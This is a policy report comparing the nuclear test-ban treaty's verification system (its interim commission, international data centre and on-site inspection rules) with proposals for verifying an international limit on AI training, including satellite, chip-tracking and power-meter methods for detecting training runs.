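In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a Group of Scientific Experts, with seismologists from both sides of the Cold War, to work out how countries could pool their earthquake records to detect nuclear tests. Before formal negotiations on the CTBT began in 1994, the group designed a system for exchanging data and ran worldwide trials of it in 1984 and 1991. A third trial began in 1995, during the negotiations. When the Commission opened in 1996, it inherited a design that scientists from rival states had already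 tested together.

The closest AI counterpart is the third stage of MIRI's plan, in which two rivals test a verification method before a limit binds either of them. Belfield's safety institutes would also bring government experts together early, but at first they would test what models can do, which takes different skills from detecting a hidden training run. An AI equivalent of the Geneva group would need something like a shared test cluster, where one side runs both permitted and forbidden work and the other tries to tell them apart.

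None of these plans explicitly includes a provisional AI secretariat, and neither does Andersson Sundén and colleagues' proposal for AI inspections, although it takes its architecture from the CTBTO. Such a proposal may well exist elsewhere. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) argues for building monitoring early in another field, stratospheric aerosol injection, which would cool the planet with reflective particles high in the atmosphere. It uses the CTBT as one of its examples and concludes that states should develop shared monitoring well before anyone deploys the technique.

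### Would an interim body work for AI?

The case for an interim AI body has three premises: a verification system takes a long time to build, states will pay for one without being bound by a treaty, and its data are useful before the treaty is in force.

The test ban supports the premise about time less strongly than it first appears to. The network is still incomplete after 29 years, but part of the delay was political, since the CTBTO credits recent progress at long-stalled stations to political agreements and outreach. A usable network existed much sooner. Mayhew and Höfter note that the Commission took over some existing national stations at the start, and the scientists in Geneva had been preparing for two decades.

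An AI treaty may need the time more, at least if verification relies on mechanisms built into chips, as Baker suggests. Somebody has to design these chips, manufacture them and install them in data centres before inspectors can check anything. If that work started only at entry into force, 120 days would be far too short.

A verification system for AI would also age faster while its treaty was pending. Even in the test-ban network, equipment at some older stations is becoming obsolete, and the secretariat in Vienna is drawing up its technical needs for keeping the network going until 2048. The current phase of rebuilding its software for seismic and sound data began in December 2018 and was still under way in 2025. The waves from an underground explosion have not changed since 1996, but AI chips go out of date within years or even months, by Belfield's estimate. An interim AI secretariat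 that waited as long as the one in Vienna would probably have to replace its whole system several times.

States have paid over $3 billion towards checking compliance with a ban that does not bind them, and some give more than they owe. The United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, has donated the analysis software on which the data centre's new system is based and has helped to detect radioactive gases.

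The Commission's budget traditionally rises only with inflation, and some members argue that the network should not receive full maintenance because it is only provisional until the treaty enters into force. Others reply that neglecting the stations now will lead to much higher costs later, and that they already provide valuable data. An AI body would need more money per employee if it had to match what AI companies pay. Andersson Sundén and colleagues give a salary range for senior engineers that starts at $500,000. At that rate, salaries for a professional staff the size of Vienna's, 227 people, would total $113.5 million, about four-fifths of the CTBTO's 2025 budget.

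The comparison with AI is weakest on the usefulness of interim data. The data collected in Vienna are clearly useful. All six North Korean tests took place while the system was provisional, and the area to which it could narrow an explosion's location shrank from 880 square kilometres in 2006 to 109 in 2017, partly because there were more stations and partly because the last test was larger. About 2,000 authorised users in 153 states have access to the data, which they can also use for work on tsunamis, climate and whale behaviour, so a government has reasons besides the ban to keep a station running.

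Unlike test-ban monitoring data, a register of AI chips has no harmless secondary use, and companies would regard much of it as a trade secret. Most nuclear powers have voluntarily refrained from testing since the 1990s, so detecting an explosion is rare and alarming. Large AI training runs, however, would be legal and frequent until a treaty took effect, and an interim secretariat would mostly record ordinary business. Those records could still be valuable, because inspectors who know what normal activity looks like are more likely to notice a change, and a state can't easily hide chips it has already reported. But governments would have to hand over sensitive information years before they got any restraint from their rivals in return.

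A successful interim body may also make ratification less urgent. A signatory already has the data and a seat in the Commission, so ratifying would mainly add obligations, including the duty to admit inspectors once the treaty is in force. Russia's behaviour fits this. It kept its membership and access to the data after withdrawing its ratification in 2023, and in 2025 the secretariat still listed a course for station operators in Russia among its recent activities.

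The theory does not fit most of the other missing states well. India, North Korea and Pakistan never signed, so they have no membership to protect. The US Senate rejected the treaty when the Commission was less than three years old. The chemical weapons treaty entered into force after four years, even though it also had a preparatory commission. Andersson Sundén and colleagues tested whether the design of an agreement explains its ratification gap. They found no significant effect from the number of verification mechanisms, the dispute procedures or whether the agreement has two parties or many. They think domestic politics is the more likely cause, such as the two-thirds majority a treaty needs in the US Senate, or strategic calculation and bargaining between ministries in China. They did not test the effect of interim bodies, so the theory could still be right, but there is little evidence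 for it.

An interim body probably makes little difference to ratification either way. *From Particles to Policy* concludes from the CTBT that technical means are "necessary but not sufficient" to overcome political barriers. Waiting is also risky, because the longer a signed treaty goes unratified, the more likely a new government will want something else.

Belfield's chip agreement and MIRI's earlier draft would both put pressure on states to join in a way the test ban cannot, by restricting sales of AI chips to those that stay outside. That might bring in countries that import their chips. It would do much less to persuade the United States, which is one of the few countries that control the supply, and whose Senate would still have to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority.

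## A worldwide sensor network and what it could detect of AI training

An interim body for AI would need something to measure. The test-ban treaty's interim body in Vienna measures explosions, and its network is useful for three reasons. The signal crosses borders, so foreign stations can pick it up. Governments agreed in advance where the stations would stand, so nobody has to negotiate access after a suspicious event. And a tester can't switch the signal off, though a very small explosion may be too faint to detect. AI training, by contrast, gives off little that crosses a border, its sites keep changing, and the signal that is hardest to suppress can be read only from close by.

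### What escapes from a data centre

During a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange results over the data centre's internal network, which outsiders do not see. In *How to Catch a GPU*, a review of ways to enforce AI agreements, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) describe traffic over the public internet, such as downloads of training data, as modest and intermittent. Cooling fans and compressors shake the ground, but detecting the vibrations requires sensors near the suspected building. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat seismic and acoustic sensing as a way to confirm suspicions rather than to search for data centres.

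Satellites can photograph a big AI data centre without anyone's permission, and its cooling equipment is distinctive. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts (MW) and could fit into about 2,000 square metres. It needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, and in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. Smaller sites look much more like ordinary buildings. The last column of the table extends Scher and colleagues' calculation for 16 H100s to larger clusters running at the same speed per chip.

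| Computing power, in H100s | Power draw | What shows from outside | Data centres above this power, worldwide | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | No direct estimate | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits into a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 117 days |

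All three sizes of site could exceed the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in MIRI's draft agreement within four months, but satellites reliably find only the largest. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set their ban at 10²⁷ FLOP instead. Exceeding that limit within a year would take about 32,000 H100s, and a site of that size is hard to miss unless someone is hiding it. A lower limit is therefore harder to check from outside. This problem grows as training methods improve, because a prudent limit then has to be lower.

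The evidence for the 10 MW boundary is thin. It comes from a data-centre classifier by Joshua Clymer, which recognised every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all those below, of which there were only four. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one open study can't establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They think nobody could rule out with full confidence a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner were actively hiding it, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

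The counts of data centres are also rough. Koopmanschap and Barten take them from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who gave their range for data centres above 10 MW as a 70 per cent confidence interval and thought it was probably too low because it missed some corporate and Chinese sites. The figures cover data centres of every kind, so most of the smaller ones may have nothing to do with AI.

Counting chips is another way to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. The research organisation Epoch AI has located the facilities that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, though it looked only for large sites. It could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would trace much of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden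 cluster. It is 100 times the size at which satellites can reliably detect one.

The search for hidden sites would be easier in one respect than the test-ban network's search for nuclear tests, which has to continue indefinitely. If states tracked every new chip from the factory onwards, they would have to find the hidden sites only once, at the start of the agreement, because no new chips could reach those sites later. Scher and colleagues estimate that an AI chip works for a few years, so a hidden stock would also lose its value.

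### Where the stations would stand

Under the test-ban treaty, host states own and operate the monitoring stations, subject to the authority of the treaty's secretariat. A host could in principle shut its station down, but that would matter little because many other stations would still record a nuclear test.

Power meters at data centres would not back each other up in this way, because each would cover only one site. The number needed is manageable for large sites. Putting a meter at every data centre above 10 MW would take between 335 and 1,325 meters, about one to four times the 337 facilities in the test-ban network. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 MW would raise the number to at least 10,000.

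The list of AI monitoring sites would also go out of date much faster than the list of test-ban stations. States can move a test-ban station by a simplified procedure if the countries directly affected agree, but they rarely need to because a good location for seismic monitoring stays good. An AI monitoring body would have to find out each time a company opened a data centre and then add the site to its list.

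### The four data sources in Uppsala's network

The Global AI Monitoring Network that Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose would use power-grid data, semiconductor export data, "cloud API patterns" and voluntary telemetry. They don't say who would supply any of it, so the table gives the likely suppliers.

| Source | Likely producer | Who could withhold or falsify it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|---|
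| Power-grid data | Electricity companies and grid operators | Those companies, or their government | That a large, steady load exists |
| Chip export data | Chip makers, exporters and customs offices | Exporters and the governments on either side | That hardware exists, and who received it |
| Cloud usage patterns | Companies that rent out computing | Those companies, or their government | Something of what rented chips are doing |
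| Voluntary telemetry | Data-centre operators | The operator under suspicion | In principle, what the chips are doing |

Unlike most commercial buildings, data centres draw about the same power day and night, so a utility can pick out a 10 MW site. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, with an estimated combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Utility records can therefore narrow a search, especially alongside satellite images, but the size of a load doesn't show whether the power is used for AI.

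Export records are stronger evidence because few companies make the parts. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only three companies supply the fast memory that goes with them. A buyer would find it hard to suppress every record of a large order. But export data don't include chips that stay in the country where they were made, and Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging supply chain of its own. Customs records also can't show whether a chip is used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

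An API is the interface through which a customer's software sends requests to a cloud company's machines. "Cloud API patterns" presumably means records of how customers use rented chips or hosted models. Cloud companies already collect some of this information, but it doesn't cover companies that train on their own chips, which have no outside provider to report them. The cloud provider may also be one of the companies the treaty is meant to restrain.

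Telemetry is the data that machines report about themselves, such as how busy the chips are and how much memory they use. It could reveal the most about what a data centre is doing, but operators would supply it voluntarily. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that these readings come from hardware under the operator's control. Trusting them would require tamper-resistant monitoring methods that do not exist yet.

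In Uppsala's list, the most informative data on how computing is used come from the companies with the most reason to distort them. Grid and export data come from parties with less at stake, but they mainly show where computing might be. Test-ban monitoring has much less of this problem, because the same seismic waves reach stations in rival countries and any government can compare the records.

### Training as a rhythm in the power supply

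A power meter might avoid this trade-off, since it can provide some evidence of how chips are being used without relying on the operator's hardware. In a large training run, the chips compute together and then exchange results, and their power draw drops during the exchange. The cycle repeats about once a second. Inference, which means running a finished model for its users, has no such regular cycle because requests arrive and finish at different times.

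In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested whether a meter on the whole facility could detect the regular power pattern of training. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one in which a single job used nine-tenths of the power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The main job was training in some simulations and inference in others, and the detector had to identify which.

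What makes this difficult is that the beat wanders. All the chips wait for the slowest one, so an overheating chip or a congested connection changes the timing of the whole run. The detector, which uses a method from passive sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy, therefore follows the beat as it moves:

1. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame it measures how far every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out from the typical level.
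3. It looks for the path through the frames with the highest total contrast, and subtracts a penalty whenever the path changes frequency, so that a slowly drifting beat scores well and random noise does not.
4. It raises an alarm if the average score passes a threshold that only 1 per cent of readings without a large training run exceed.

When the operator did not try to hide training runs, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of them from one five-minute reading, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency caught 98 per cent when the signal's frequency stayed constant, but only 23 per cent when it drifted by 0.4 cycles a second.

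The meter can be quite basic. The main tests assumed 20 readings a second, but detection still held up at 2 a second (2 Hz) if each reading averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the method caught only a third of the runs. The 2 Hz figure is for a meter without a filter against fast fluctuations, and a filtered one would need about 3.4 Hz. Ordinary utility records of daily consumption are far too coarse, so Uppsala's power-grid data could become evidence of training only if someone installed faster meters.

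Kimpson and colleagues also simulated operators who knew how the detector worked and tried eight ways of evading it. Most barely helped. The most effective hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute readings, but a large run lasts for weeks, so evidence can be combined across many readings. The researchers compared each reading with 5,000 simulated readings without a large training run, converted the result into a number and multiplied a running total by it. Unremarkable readings shrink the total, suspicious ones increase it, and the alarm sounds when it passes 1,000. Over a day, this method caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used the strongest concealment, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per run.

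Accumulating evidence over many readings also keeps the number of false alarms manageable. A day contains 288 five-minute readings. If each were judged on its own, a 1 per cent error rate would mean about three false alarms a day at every site, or between 1,000 and 4,000 a day across all data centres above 10 MW, which is more than any inspectorate could follow up.

For nearly all of the 13 per cent that went undetected, the evidence did not build up on average, so a longer watch with the same test would not help. But an operator using that concealment needed 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result. Kimpson and colleagues measured this on a language model with 30 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model, and they leave open whether the increase would be as large at full scale.

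The bigger reservation is that the data are simulated. The training half of the simulation draws on published measurements of data centres, but the authors devised the inference half themselves and have not checked it against real readings. The detector also picks up a regular schedule rather than training itself. Some ordinary work, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight, may follow a similar pattern, and any smaller training run that the treaty allowed would too.

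Measurements have begun at a smaller scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used current sensors on a single H200, a more recent NVIDIA chip. Training should be detectable at the level of a whole building because power drops while chips exchange results, but a single chip has no others to exchange results with, so this test could not show that drop.

Even if the method works as well in practice as in the simulation, the meter must be installed on the power supply of the data centre it monitors. The verifier would own the meter and seal it against tampering, but the host country would have to allow its installation. Norway, by contrast, did not need North Korea's permission to record its 2017 nuclear test. A power meter can therefore help to check a data centre that a state has declared, but it cannot help to find a secret one.

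Much of the technical work on AI verification also starts from a known site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), which proposes a way to record everything that enters and leaves a cluster, puts undeclared computing "fully outside of the scope". Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and their verification and found that they gave less attention to finding hidden sites than to controlling known ones. Two of the eight, including *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, had no method for finding hidden sites. Verification of the test ban, by contrast, focuses mainly on detecting hidden activity.

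### Why the electricity bill does not reveal the FLOP count

A limit on training computation also requires a measure of how much computing took place. Every operation uses energy, so the electricity total looks like a natural one. In their companion study, Kimpson and colleagues write the energy *E* that a site uses as

*E* = *r* × *C* + *E*₀

where *C* is the number of operations, *r* the average energy that each one costs and *E*₀ the energy for everything else, such as cooling. The meter gives only *E*. The cost per operation varies a good deal with the number format and the data, so the same electricity total fits many different amounts of computing.

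They measured the width of this range on NVIDIA's A100 chips as a fraction of the machine's full-speed capacity. In the worst case, even a verifier with a perfect meter could not rule out hidden computing equal to 1.16 times that capacity. (The figure can exceed one because the chips run some number formats faster than others.) A real operator might be unable to meet all the worst-case assumptions at once, but an actual test schedule still hid computing equal to at least 0.41 times capacity.

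The cluster of 10,000 chips from the start of this report reaches 10²⁵ FLOP in roughly 29 days with 40 per cent of its capacity. If the A100 result, a hidden share of 0.41, carried over, the cluster could complete a hidden run of that size within a month without using a suspicious amount of electricity. Under the tightest restrictions considered, the hidden share fell to 0.059, and the same run would take more than six months. Those restrictions go far beyond metering electricity and include the right to re-run the operator's declared work.

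Seismologists also have to estimate an explosion's size from an indirect signal, but the legality of a nuclear test does not depend on its size. Under an AI treaty with a FLOP threshold, an error in estimating the size of a training run could determine whether the run was judged legal.

### National technical means in a multilateral treaty

Satellites are the closest equivalent in AI monitoring to a distant seismometer, and governments own most of the best ones. An AI treaty would therefore depend heavily on national technical means, and it would matter whether the treaty protected them from interference.

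Two of the AI proposals disagree about whether there is a precedent for a multilateral treaty that bars interference with such monitoring. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found clauses against interference only in bilateral treaties, and conclude that a multilateral AI treaty with such a clause "would be novel". Scher and colleagues cite the CTBT, which is multilateral, as a precedent.

Scher and colleagues are right. Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows each party to use information from its own technical means (paragraph 5) and forbids other parties to interfere with them (paragraph 6). According to FAS, interference includes destroying, blinding or jamming them. The Uppsala group almost certainly had the text, since the Alva Myrdal Centre has a copy in its collection. Whoever coded the database may have filed the clause under another heading.

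The mistake barely weakens the proposal, because nearly every country has already signed a treaty that provides the same protection.

FAS recounts that some states wanted to keep national technical means out of the CTBT because the countries with the best satellites could use them selectively against everyone else. The United States insisted on including them, and the objectors obtained a reference to respect for the sovereignty of states. The same objection would probably come up over AI, where the United States and China lead in both satellites and computing.

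Paragraph 6 also lets states protect sensitive sites and activities unrelated to the treaty. That exception would be much harder to apply to a data centre, where any violation would take place on the same machines that hold trade secrets. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further than the CTBT's rule on interference by also forbidding deliberate concealment from national technical means. Uppsala's finding that only bilateral treaties have such a clause may well be correct on this point, since the general provisions of Article IV don't ban concealment. For AI, the ban on concealment may be more valuable than the ban on interference, because even without jamming, a satellite can image only the outside of a building.

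## An international data centre and national data centres

National technical means favour the countries that can afford them. A government with no satellites and few seismometers would have to rely on a richer government's account of what happened at a distant test site. The test-ban treaty addresses this through the International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna, which offers every member the same readings and analysis and leaves each to decide what they mean. Giovannini quotes Tibor Tóth, a former head of the CTBTO, who argued that the system's credibility depends on this "open and equal access" as well as on its technical performance.

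### From raw readings to a screened bulletin

The network that carries the readings to Vienna uses time stamps and digital signatures, which help the IDC check that nobody has altered them. Software then searches each station's record for signals and notes when each one arrived, how strong it was and where it came from. The hard part is working out which signals from different stations belong to the same event, since a typical day brings more than 100 earthquakes, according to the CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*. The results come out in stages, with the timings that the CTBTO's *International Data Centre* gives:

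| Product | When members get it | What goes into it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Event List 1 | 1 hour after the event | Automatic results from primary seismic and hydroacoustic stations |
| Standard Event List 2 | 4 hours | The same, plus auxiliary seismic and infrasound stations |
| Standard Event List 3 | 6 hours | The same, plus late data |
| Reviewed Event Bulletin | 2 days | Corrections by human analysts |
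| Standard Screened Event Bulletin | After the reviewed bulletin | An automatic filter that removes events that look natural |
| Automatic Radionuclide Report | At least 2 days after radioactivity reaches a station | Automatic results from an air sample |
| Reviewed Radionuclide Report | About 3 days after the sample is collected | Corrections by human analysts |

The two-day target for the reviewed bulletin applies once the treaty is in force. So far the IDC has aimed for ten days, though it finished its bulletin on North Korea's 2017 test in two. The automatic lists have become faster. In 2008 they took two, six and twelve hours, according to the CTBTO's *Data Processing at the International Data Centre*.

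Analysts review every event on the third list. They discard events that never happened, add signals that the software missed and correct the locations. They also fix cases where the software merged two events into one or split one into two. Only about half of the events remain after the review.

The filter that follows relies on differences in how earthquakes and explosions shake the ground. An earthquake typically produces small P-waves, which arrive first, and large S-waves, which arrive later. In an explosion, the P-waves are usually much larger than the S-waves. A station in South Korea recorded this contrast between North Korea's first test, in 2006, and an earthquake in the same region four years earlier. The software also compares the waves that pass through the earth with those that travel along its surface, and checks the event's depth, because nobody can set off an explosion very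 deep underground.

In a conference poster, Villagrán, Mialle and Graham of the IDC expect the screening software to remove 32 per cent of the reviewed events, so the screened bulletin would still contain the other 68 per cent. Of all reviewed events, 35 per cent are too weak for the software to consider, with a magnitude below 3.5, and 19 per cent have too little data. The software examines the remaining 14 per cent but cannot dismiss them. Analysts have listed about 760,000 events over 25 years, or roughly 83 a day, so this last group would amount to about a dozen events a day.

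Analysts cannot tell from a radioactive particle alone where it came from, so they use weather data to trace the air backwards from the station to the areas it could have crossed. They can also model the air's movement forwards from a suspected test site to predict which stations the radioactive material might reach.

### Pooling, analysing and judging

The IDC collects everyone's data in one place and analyses them, but it does not decide whether someone has broken the rules. Under the treaty's Protocol, final judgements on the nature of any event "shall remain the responsibility of States Parties". Once the treaty is in force, the Executive Council would take up the separate question of whether an event amounts to a violation. Its decisions on matters of substance normally need the votes of two-thirds of its members, or 34 of 51.

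Besides the bulletins, members have a right to all the stored data, raw or processed, and may ask for the techniques the IDC used to analyse them. A government can also give the IDC its own screening criteria, which the centre must apply automatically to its standard products, free of charge. The output counts as that government's product. If a government asks the IDC's experts to help identify a particular event, the result also counts as that government's product, although every other member may see it. These rules let a country with few seismologists use the IDC's computers and staff without making the IDC responsible for the conclusion.

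Most national data centres are existing institutions, such as earthquake institutes or radiation agencies, and some countries divide the work among several. The centres receive the IDC's data, analyse it themselves and advise their governments. In countries with monitoring stations, they may also help run the stations and send the readings to Vienna.

Countries have equal access to the data but differ in their ability to use them. Authorised users come from 153 states, which leaves 34 of the 187 signatories with none. Since 2022, the CTBTO has tried to close this gap with a programme that has helped 17 states set up or revive a national data centre, including Somalia and Latvia in 2025. The CTBTO also gives members a free software package called "NDC in a box". Even so, a small country with a newly equipped office will probably turn to a more experienced ally when an event is hard to interpret.

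Members also have a say in how the IDC does its analysis. In 2025 their working group on verification had to approve new software for building the event lists that analysts start from. The group's waveform experts first reviewed six presentations on the change. Six outside experts, each nominated by a different government, evaluated a trial of the centre's functions. This oversight matters because a flawed method could mislead every member, and those without their own experts would be unlikely to notice.

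The drawback of this separation is that nobody in Vienna will announce that a country has carried out a nuclear test, even when the evidence is overwhelming, and governments with political reasons to ignore the test can do so. But the separation also makes it easier for rivals to share one centre. Russia, China and the United States can all accept a magnitude and a location from the IDC without giving its staff the authority to accuse them.

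### Who would see the data under MIRI's drafts

MIRI's two treaty drafts differ on who should see what a monitoring body learns. In the earlier draft, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the International Superintelligence Agency does not share what states declare about training runs unless it finds a violation. In the November 2025 agreement, the Coalition Technical Body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, and each checks compliance independently.

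| | Who pools the data | Who gets all of them | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTBT | The IDC | Every member | Each state on the event, the Executive Council on compliance |
| MIRI's earlier draft | The agency | The agency alone | The agency, at least at first |
| Scher and colleagues | The Technical Body | The United States and China | The United States and China, each for itself |

The earlier rule protects secrets better, since a company's records would go to one agency instead of dozens of governments. But nobody outside the agency could check how it pooled and analysed the records or judged compliance. A state that suspected the agency of overlooking a violation would have no data to prove it, and states might never learn of a violation the agency missed.

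Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, so each must be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction". An agency's assurance would not be enough. Their rule is closer to the CTBT's in giving national experts the underlying data and leaving the judgement to them.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues is much further from the CTBT on equality. The United States and China would have access to an Indian company's monitored training runs, while India would have no matching guarantee about American or Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues defend the two countries' special position as a reflection of "geopolitical realities", since they lead in AI and no agreement would work without them. That is a reasonable argument for getting the two to sign, but a weaker one for persuading other countries, nearly all of which the agreement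 is supposed to attract.

Neither draft attributes its rule to the CTBT. Andersson Sundén and colleagues use the CTBTO as a model but leave out its data centre. None of the three therefore shows how a centre like the one in Vienna would handle AI data.

### What computing records would give away

The main objection to such a centre is that the records of an AI data centre are more sensitive than seismic data. A seismogram can show roughly how large an explosion was, but not how to build the device. Data centre records could reveal how a company designs its models, who its customers are and whether it does military work. Few governments would want to send all that to every other member of a treaty, and most companies would oppose it.

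The CTBT's openness about its data seems to depend on how little the sensors reveal. Under the treaty's rules, the organisation may request only the data it needs and must protect confidential information about civil and military activities, and members' access to what it learns is subject to that duty. The protections for on-site inspections are much more specific. The inspected state sees the inspectors' draft report and has 48 hours to identify anything unrelated to the inspection that it does not want circulated outside the secretariat. The organisation therefore shares sensor readings freely but is careful with what inspectors learn on site, and most of the useful information about AI training is of this second kind.

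The November agreement would make this problem especially acute. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods and no new algorithms, so someone would have to examine the methods, which may be the most valuable thing a developer owns. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

A leak could also undermine the limit on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. A government that learned of a comparable advance through the monitoring system could legally train a model that would otherwise have needed about seven times the computation. Equal access to training methods, unlike equal access to seismic data, would spread the knowledge that the agreement is meant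 to contain.

A monitoring body could meet the objection by sharing only derived results. The power-meter test by Kimpson and colleagues, for example, reduces many readings to a single running total. The body could send members that total for each site and keep the readings to itself. But a government that distrusts the body has no reason to trust its total. MIRI's earlier draft has a worse version of this weakness, since members would learn, at most, that the agency had found a violation.

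The CTBT's rule on national screening offers a partial remedy. Each government could submit its own test for the monitoring body to run, and receive only the result rather than the raw data. A suspicious government could then look for patterns that the body's own software ignored. But a government could also design a test to extract information about a rival's model. Somebody would have to review the tests before the body ran them, and the same rivals would argue over who that should be. Even then, a government would have to trust that the body had run its test on genuine data.

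Tiered access would let some people see more than others. The November agreement has tiers by country, with the United States and China at the top. Access could also depend on events. The IDC already works a little like this for technical reasons, using its first event list to decide which auxiliary seismic stations to ask for more data. An AI body could similarly leave detailed records sealed at the data centre and open them only when simpler measurements looked suspicious. This would expose far less, provided the simpler measurements were good enough to trigger the request. But the operator would have a reason to tamper with the sealed records in the meantime, so the records would need something like the digital signatures that protect readings on their way to Vienna.

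The closest equivalent to the CTBT's arrangement would be a limited common feed that every member receives in full and analyses for itself. Power readings are the obvious candidate. Two readings a second from each of the 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts would total at most 229 million a day. At eight bytes each, they would take up less than 2 gigabytes. The CTBTO's network carried 36 gigabytes of data and products on an average day in 2025, so volume would be no obstacle. A national data centre with a few good analysts could run the published detection method or develop a better one.

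Competitors could, however, use power readings to learn when a company began a large training run, how long it lasted and perhaps when it failed. For a military data centre, even a change in the load might be sensitive. Delaying release by a few days would make the readings less commercially valuable and would barely hinder detection, since large runs last for weeks, but it wouldn't remove the military concern.

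A common feed of this kind might show that a site was probably training something, which would be enough if no training were allowed there. It would not show whether a permitted run had exceeded a FLOP limit or used a forbidden method. An agreement with rules like those in MIRI's drafts would probably need both power readings that every member can analyse and detailed records that stay on site until someone has a good enough reason to open them.

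## On-site inspection prompted by monitoring data

If detailed records stay sealed until there is a good enough reason to open them, someone has to decide what counts as one. The CTBT settles a similar question about when to admit foreign inspectors. The treaty and its Protocol (CTBTO, 2022) specify who may request an inspection, what evidence they need, how quickly everyone must act and what the host may keep out of sight. Monitoring data can support a government's request but cannot start an inspection on their own. No government can make a request until the treaty enters into force.

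### From a suspicion to a vote

Any party to the test-ban treaty may request an inspection on another party's territory or in an area outside any state's territory, such as the high seas. It must base the request on data from the monitoring network, technical information from its own satellites and other national means, or both. The request must give the location, depth and time of the suspicious event, with margins of error for the location and time. It must also include a map of the proposed search area and all the data behind the request. The secretariat receives requests and prepares inspections, but cannot request one itself.

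Chalmers and Wingo (2024) recount in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that some negotiators wanted to exclude evidence from national means, and that others wanted separate treatment for inspection requests that relied on it. The treaty accepts such evidence if the state gathered it in line with generally recognised principles of international law, but a government may still struggle to use it. Sharing a satellite image can reveal what the satellite can see, and other governments may not understand or trust the evidence.

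The treaty urges governments to try to resolve a concern before they request an inspection. They can question the suspected state directly, ask the Director-General, who heads the secretariat, for any relevant information it holds, or have the Executive Council put the question for them, which can take four days. A government may skip these steps if it explains why. After an inspection request, the suspected state always gets a chance to explain itself.

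| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 6 hours after the request | The Director-General has passed it to the suspected state and seeks an explanation |
| 72 hours after that question | The suspected state answers |
| 96 hours after the request | The Executive Council votes |
| 6 days after the request | The inspectors arrive in the country |
| 72 hours after their arrival | They start work |
| 25 days after approval | They send the Council a progress report |
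| 60 days after approval | The inspection ends, unless the Council extends it by up to 70 days |

The secretariat prepares the inspection while it waits for the explanation, so asking for one causes no delay. If the question goes out at hour 6, the answer can arrive as late as hour 78, leaving the Council 18 hours to study it before the voting deadline. Inspectors should be at work within nine days of the request.

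At least 30 of the Council's 51 members have to vote for an inspection, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. After the progress report, the inspectors carry on unless a majority of all members votes to stop them, so a divided Council can prevent an inspection from starting but can't use the report to end one. If the Council rejects a request as frivolous or abusive, it can make the requesting state pay for the preparations, suspend its right to request inspections or bar it from the Council for a time.

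### What the host may keep out of sight

The search area may cover up to 1,000 square kilometres and extend no more than 50 kilometres in any direction. The monitoring network could narrow the location of North Korea's first test only to an area of 880 square kilometres, which is close to the limit. Up to 40 inspectors may be in the country at once, or more during drilling, and none may be a national of the requesting or the inspected state.

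Inspectors have to start with the least intrusive methods. In the first 25 days they may take photographs, measure radiation, collect samples of soil, water and air, and listen for aftershocks. If the inspection continues, they may also use ground-penetrating radar, magnetic mapping and seismic surveys to look for an underground cavity. Drilling for radioactive samples needs a separate vote of the Council.

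The host can cover sensitive equipment and limit radiation measurements to showing whether the relevant kinds of radiation are present. It can also declare restricted sites of up to 4 square kilometres each and 50 square kilometres in total, a twentieth of the largest possible search area. The host makes the final decision on access, but it must make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in some other way, and it may not use these rights to hide a violation. The inspectors' report records how much access they got, so every party will learn of a refusal.

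The CTBT's rule on buildings is the biggest difficulty for AI inspections. Inspectors may not enter any building in the first 25 days, except to pass through it into a mine or cavern. After that, they must convince the host that they can't do their job from outside, and the host may still restrict their entry or, in exceptional cases, forbid it. This works for a test ban because the traces of an underground explosion are in the ground. In an AI inspection, it would keep inspectors out of the one place they need to see. A data centre with 10,000 H100 chips could fit into about 2,000 square metres, so a single restricted site of the maximum size has room for 2,000 such data centres. An AI treaty could copy the CTBT's timetable but would need quite different rules on access.

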